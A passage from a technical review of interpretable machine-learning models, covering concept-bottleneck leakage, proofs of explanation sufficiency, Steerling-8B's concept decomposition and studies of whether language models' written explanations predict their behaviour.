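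These measures strongly predicted how models would respond to corrections. Parisini and colleagues regard that response as the only robust indicator of interpretability in such models. As an example of the danger, they describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment may depend on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this, so it may store the information in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly deletes the information about the spread.

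Comparing totals in this way can miss some leakage. An inaccurate score loses some of the information in its concept, but leaked information may offset that loss and make the score appear as informative as the true concept. Makonnen and colleagues' measure avoids this by holding the true concepts fixed.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer. It trains one simple classifier to predict the answer from the model's scores for these concepts, and another to predict it from their true values. If the scores predict the answer much better than the true values do, they must contain information beyond these concepts. For example, a model that identifies men in photographs might store the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

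None of these measures captures how much of a prediction came through a side-channel, because a side-channel bypasses the concept scores they examine. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side-channel as a route for leakage, while Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt it from their measure. A low leakage figure is therefore reassuring only if the model has no side-channel or the side-channel's contribution is reported separately.

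### Data with a known rule

Artificial data let researchers compare an explanation with the rule that generated the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues built their robot generator to do this for concept models, since six of the ten most used data sets have noisy concept labels. It can produce 7,680 robots from nine body parts, and the researcher chooses the rule that labels them. The robots are available as images, text or tables. In the tables, every concept has its true value, so a failure there cannot come from misreading an image.

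Comparing explanations with a known rule is a good way to find out that a method omits a feature in the rule, such as feature 11, or needs a concept missing from its list. But the rule describes the data, and the model may have learned something else. If a model relies on a useless feature, a faithful explanation lists that feature and gets a lower score for it. The comparison is most informative when the model is almost as accurate as the rule allows and no other features could replace the ones in the rule. Otherwise, a simple model whose workings are fully known, such as a logistic regression, gives a fairer test of the explanation method.

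### Proving that an explanation is sufficient

Randomly changing the features outside an explanation can miss the one change that would alter the prediction. A proof of sufficiency covers every permitted change, and such proofs are easier for additive models because the score is a sum of separate terms. Refaeli and colleagues calculate how far each term could move the score towards the opposite answer if the features outside the explanation varied. If these movements add up to no more than the size of the score, the prediction cannot change.

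The first household in the poverty example had a score of 0.4. Suppose the number of people per sleeping room can vary between one and five.

| Feature | Contribution now | Lowest possible | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thatched roof | +1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| People per sleeping room | +2.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Owns chickens | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The chickens are the only feature that can vary without possibly changing the prediction, so the smallest sufficient explanation consists of the roof and the crowding. If the model uses one neural network per feature instead of fixed weights, a program called a verifier has to bound each loss, but the number of checks grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

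Terms for pairs of features complicate the sum because one feature can appear in several terms. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, two terms share a feature and contribute −2 and +3 if it is 0, or +3 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 either way. Bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of −4, which would require the feature to be 0 and 1 at once. The stricter form of sufficiency uses this overly pessimistic bound because it is faster to compute. If the groups of linked features are small, the method can bound each group as a whole and find the smallest explanation that is sufficient in the ordinary sense.

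The table shows results for the second approach when inputs can change by at most 0.1. The comparison method starts with all the features and drops them one at a time as long as the verifier can still prove that the remaining ones are sufficient.

| Data set | Smallest explanation (% of features) | One-at-a-time method (% of features) | Time, smallest (s) | Time, one at a time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
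| COMPAS | 19.7 | 31.5 | 40 | 1,334 |
| German credit | 31.3 | 66.3 | 216 | 3,064 |
| Home equity credit | 21.1 | 55.2 | 710 | 2,991 |
| California housing | 15.7 | 16.9 | 50 | 10 |
| Breast cancer | 1.6 | 2.4 | 46 | 172 |

Keeping the groups small lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points compared with models that had a term for every pair. Each explanation still took 40 seconds to 12 minutes on average, which is too slow for many uses. On a bicycle-hire data set, terms for up to four features raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the search became much harder as the groups grew.

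At least half of the explanations for the breast cancer data must have been empty, because the standard version of this data set has 30 features and 1.6% of 30 is about half a feature per patient. An empty explanation satisfies the guarantee if no change of up to 0.1 can alter the prediction, but a doctor cannot learn from it why the model predicted cancer. Allowing larger changes would make the explanations more informative and usually longer.

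One way to keep explanations short is to accept a small risk of error. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of a loan approval that needs six conditions for a full guarantee. Two of them, on income and debt, might be enough to give the same decision for 98% of applicants who meet both. Their method is post-hoc and treats the model as a black box, but this kind of error rate could also apply to a built-in explanation. Finding the best explanation of this kind is intractable for neural networks in general, so they rely on samples and a related error that is easier to minimise.

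### Choosing a test for each form of explanation

When a model computes its weights from a separate context, the most useful input change is to substitute another case's features while keeping the context. If the weights on crowding encode the predicted class, no substitution will change that class, which reveals the encoding that deletion missed. Some substitutions will be unrealistic, such as pairing a city image with a farm's survey answers, so it is better to exchange answers between cases with similar contexts.

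| Form of explanation | Suitable test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a separate context | Substitute another case's features and keep the weights | Whether the context led to sensible weights |
| Weights from the features they multiply | Change a feature and let the network compute new weights | The effect of changes nobody tried |
| Mask or selected words | STRIPE-X, with labels from the model under test | Encoding that the estimated probabilities fail to show |
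| Part of a graph | Sufficiency and necessity, reported separately | Which of several interchangeable parts the model used |
| Concept scores | Information about the answer beyond the true concepts | Information that passes through a side-channel |
| Terms of an additive model | Proof of sufficiency over a stated range | Whether the selected features are necessary |

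## Can large language models be built to explain themselves this way?

A concept bottleneck model makes one prediction for each photograph. A language model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token (a word or part of a word), chosen from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. To explain its writing this way, it would need a list of concepts and their contributions for every token. Sorting finished texts into a few classes is much easier to explain, because each text needs only one such list.

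### Classifying texts through named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer on top of RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model. The layer gives a text one score per concept and sets negative scores to zero. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class, so each concept contributes its score times a weight, as in the yellow warbler example. ChatGPT wrote the concepts, from 208 for film reviews to 476 for encyclopaedia entries. The concepts for Yelp reviews include "Overpriced" and "Amazing flavors".

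Asking a language model whether each concept applied to each training text would have taken 267 million queries for the encyclopaedia data alone. Sun and colleagues instead used a model that turns any text into a list of numbers, and scored each concept by the dot product of its list with the text's. They corrected these scores before training on them, which made a large difference to accuracy:

| Model | Film reviews (%) | Yelp (%) | News (%) | Encyclopaedia (%) |
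|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Concept layer, uncorrected scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Concept layer, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |

The correction uses the class label of each training text. ChatGPT wrote a separate list of concepts for each class, and the correction sets a concept's score to zero in any training text from a different class. "Overpriced" therefore gets a zero in every favourable review, including one that praises the food but complains about the bill. This removes some real errors, but it also trains the layer to make the score depend on the reviewer's overall verdict. This problem is called task leakage, and it may account for part of the gain in accuracy.

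One of their experiments is consistent with this. When Sun and colleagues deleted "Overpriced" from the trained model, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. According to a separate language model, 2,162 of them, or 79%, clearly described something as overpriced, so the deletion mostly affected reviews that fit the name. In the other 564, either the checking model missed a complaint about price or the "Overpriced" score had reflected more general dissatisfaction.

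Sun and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether the texts that scored highest for a concept matched its name. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. In a second task, workers compared two models' explanations and preferred the new model's more often. They call both tests measures of faithfulness, but the second measures plausibility, like the radiologists' ranking of X-rays.

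### Steering generated text

For text generation, Sun and colleagues added a concept layer to the 8-billion-parameter model Llama3-8B. The concepts were the classes of each data set, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. Four concept values cannot determine which of 100,000 tokens comes next, so the model also has a parallel layer of unnamed units. A final linear layer adds the contributions of both layers to score each token.

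The final layer could rely on the unnamed units instead of the concepts. To discourage this, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier's predictions uniform across concepts. They tested whether the concepts controlled the text by setting one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generating 100 tokens, and using another classifier to identify the topic or sentiment.

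| Data | On target with the extra training (%) | On target without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82 | 57 |
| Yelp | 95 | 69 |
| News | 85 | 52 |
| Encyclopaedia | 76 | 21 |

The text was somewhat less fluent on three of the four data sets. Fluency was measured by perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well. On Yelp, the perplexity was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B. Sun and colleagues consider such differences small because incoherent text can have a perplexity of about 500.

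Setting a concept to 100 shows that it can influence the text, but not how much it influences the text in normal use. The training removes information from the unnamed units only if a linear classifier can find it there. An explanation of a sports report could also list "sport" for every token without explaining why the model chose "goalkeeper" rather than "referee", a choice that would depend mostly on the unnamed units.

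### A concept list for every token

John Hewitt and colleagues introduced an earlier design, the Backpack language model, in 2023. Each word has several vectors that tend to capture its different senses. The model predicts from a weighted sum of these vectors, with weights that depend on the context. The vectors have no labels, so a reader has to work out what each one means by looking at which tokens it makes more likely.

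Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, has far more concepts, many of them named. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64, whereas most language models write one token at a time from left to right.

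Before the final layer, an ordinary language model represents each position in the text as a list of numbers, h. Steerling-8B writes this list as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, and u is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model found during training. ε is the residual, which is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. The final layer is linear, so the score of a token y splits in the same way:

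score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the final layer's list of weights for that token. A concept's contribution is its activation (between 0 and 1) times the dot product of its vector with W_y. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. To explain a longer passage, it adds up each concept's contributions across its tokens.

In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Investing and Capital Markets", "Risk and Danger", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". This list describes the topic and manner of the answer but does not include the argument that a single stock is risky because one company can fail.

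Language models also did most of the concept naming. One attached about 500 million tags to short passages from 6.6 million documents. Guide Labs grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. It then had the language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then labelled the whole training corpus.

To check the concept names, Guide Labs showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. The reviewers judged 55% of these word lists to be recognisable ideas, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. This supports the names as descriptions of the labelled text, but does not show whether the model's own vectors match them. A language model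 rated that match separately, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

The labels are also less precise than a token-by-token explanation suggests. They state that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, without marking the words that express it. If kₜ is the concept's activation at token t, training compares the label with

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

A single activation near 1 anywhere in the passage makes this close to 1, so the concept loss alone does not train the model to attach "Risk and Danger" to the word "risk".

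Somebody has to examine the unnamed concepts afterwards to work out what they mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. These discoveries are useful, but the reader has to rely on somebody's interpretation, as with the learned concepts of self-explaining networks.

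### How much passes through the named concepts?

The three parts always add up to h, as the technical report notes, because the residual is defined as ε = h − k − u. Replacing the concept vectors with random ones would therefore leave every token's score unchanged, since the residual would absorb the difference. The concept list accounts for the score exactly, but the score does not depend on it. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised a similar worry that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions.

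Training provides a partial answer. Guide Labs randomly dropped 10% of the residual during the main run and 30% in a later stage, which pushes the model to put useful information into k and u. It then measured how much of each token's score comes from the concepts:

concept share = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average is 87.6% for the finished model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, had given a figure of over 84%.

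This share does little to explain why the model ranked one token above another, because the ranking depends only on the difference between their scores. In the invented example below, the formula attributes 87% of the score for "stock" to the concepts.

| Part of the score | "stock" | "bond" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Unnamed concepts | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Residual | +1.3 | −0.7 |
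| Total | 10.3 | 8.3 |

The model's odds in favor of "stock" are e², or about 7 to 1, entirely because of the residual. A more informative measure would apply the same split to the difference between the chosen token's score and the runner-up's.

Removing the residual from the trained model is a better test, because the output then has to come from the concepts. The release announcement reports that this has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the named and unnamed concepts together contain most of what those tasks need, but it does not show how much comes from the named concepts alone, and there are three times as many unnamed ones. The 87.6% figure also combines the two. A stricter test would remove both the unnamed concepts and the residual.

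In a trial with models of about 1 billion parameters, training without a residual from the start reduced accuracy on HellaSwag from about 36% to 31%. HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, so random guessing scores 25%. The model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, so Guide Labs kept the residual.

Steering, which adds a concept's vector to the network's internal state, provides further but weaker evidence. After the main training run, about a third of the rarer concepts stayed inactive however strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. Further training with such additions helped. On a scale from 0 to 2, the finished model scored 1.25 for expressing the requested concept and 1.06 for text quality, with a combined score of 1.15. Describing the concept in the prompt had given the earlier version a combined score of 1.16. Because steering adds the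 vector in earlier layers, it changes much more than one row of the explanation. It shows that the model can respond to a concept, but not that a listed concept produced a particular sentence.

### The cost in accuracy

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 49.3% for DeepSeek 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, the best of the six models in the comparison. Guide Labs points out that these models used 2 to 16 times as much compute for training. Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which it scored 44.4% and Llama 2 scored 13.1%. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B averages 52.9%, behind Llama 2 at 54.0% and DeepSeek at 54.6%. Steerling-8B had received extra mathematical data late in training.

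These models differ from Steerling-8B in their data, training and basic design, so the comparison cannot isolate how much the concepts reduce performance. To measure that, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept module. It concluded that the module causes a small, fixed change in how performance improves with computing power, and that the loss does not grow with scale.

The evidence for this is narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the report suggests. The compute budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only from 10¹⁹ to about 10²⁰ operations, a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², and its closest counterpart without concepts is far smaller. Extrapolating from the small models with concepts predicted Steerling-8B's validation loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72. That shows the design scales predictably, but an ordinary model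 of the same size, trained on the same data, might have done better.

The module's size is less of a concern. It accounts for about 4% of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the share shrinks in larger models if the number of concepts stays the same.

### Explanations that a model writes in words

Most people who want an explanation from a language model ask for one. The model then writes a reason in ordinary sentences, which is far easier to read than a list of 160 contributions. But the sentences can't be summed to give the answer, as contributions can, and the model may write them after it has answered.

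Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether such explanations help someone predict the model's other answers. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then reads about a similar patient and guesses what the first model will answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

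gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

The study covered 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, which newer models have since replaced. It used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven data sets on health, business and ethics, with five predictors. The related questions came from real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd inputs that random changes often produce.

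For every model, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for a gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models gave more helpful explanations in the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of their own decision criteria that an outside observer lacks.

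Some explanations were badly misleading. For about 15% of the explanations from the smallest Qwen model, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The figure was about 6% to 9% for the larger models in the published table. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. In the income data, however, explanations were most often misleading when education or occupation changed, while sex and race made little difference.

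This evidence is about behaviour, and an explanation can help a predictor even if it played no part in producing the answer, just as a post-hoc linear model can predict the outputs of a classifier that works differently inside. In the study, the order of answer and explanation was random, so some explanations came after the answer and could not have influenced it. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion using the reasoning that models write before answering, but even this reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

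Built-in explanations have the opposite weakness. Steerling-8B's contributions add up exactly for a given token, but they may not help anyone predict what it will write for a slightly different prompt, because the network computes new activations for that prompt. Similarly, in the x² example, a correct sum gave the wrong idea of what would happen if x changed. Mayne and colleagues' test could measure this too, by giving predictors the list of concepts instead of a written explanation.

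### Is adapting to a prompt the same as generating weights?

A language model can also adapt without stating any weights or reasons. It can use labelled examples in a prompt to label a new case while its parameters stay the same. A contextual explanation network adapts by generating weights that a reader can inspect. In July 2026, Yao and colleagues proved that both kinds of adaptation are equivalent to kernel ridge regression, a classical method, when the prediction is linear, the loss is squared and the features are fixed.

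In the explicit version, the weights are θ(c) = Bψ(c), where ψ(c) is a fixed list of numbers describing the context and B is a table learned with a penalty λ on its squared entries.

The kernel version never computes B. It multiplies each training case's similarity to the new case by a fitted coefficient and adds up the results:

similarity = (x · x′) × (ψ(c) · ψ(c′))

With a single training case (x = 2, ψ = 1, target 1) and λ = 1, the explicit method minimises (1 − 2B)² + B², which gives B = 0.4. For a new case with x = 3 in the same context, it predicts 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. In the kernel version, the training case has a similarity of 4 with itself, so its coefficient is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. Its similarity to the new case is 6, so the prediction is again 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the new context had ψ = 0.5, both methods would predict 0.6.

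One prediction can therefore be explained exactly in two ways, by the weights on features or by the influence of earlier cases. If a language model adapted to the examples in its prompt in this way, a researcher could in principle write out the weights it was implicitly using.

Real language models are far from meeting these conditions. They come closest to being linear, since the last layer computes token scores as weighted sums. But training uses the logarithm of a softmax probability over the whole vocabulary instead of squared loss, so no formula like the one above gives the solution. They are further from having fixed features. Training shapes the features in every layer, and even in a finished model, the representation of one example in a prompt depends on the text around it, so adding a third example can change how similar two others are.

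A proof that a network could adapt through kernel ridge regression does not show that a trained network does. Even if a trained network did, the recovered weights would apply to the thousands of numbers in its internal state (4,096 at each position in Steerling-8B), which a person cannot interpret without some way of naming them.
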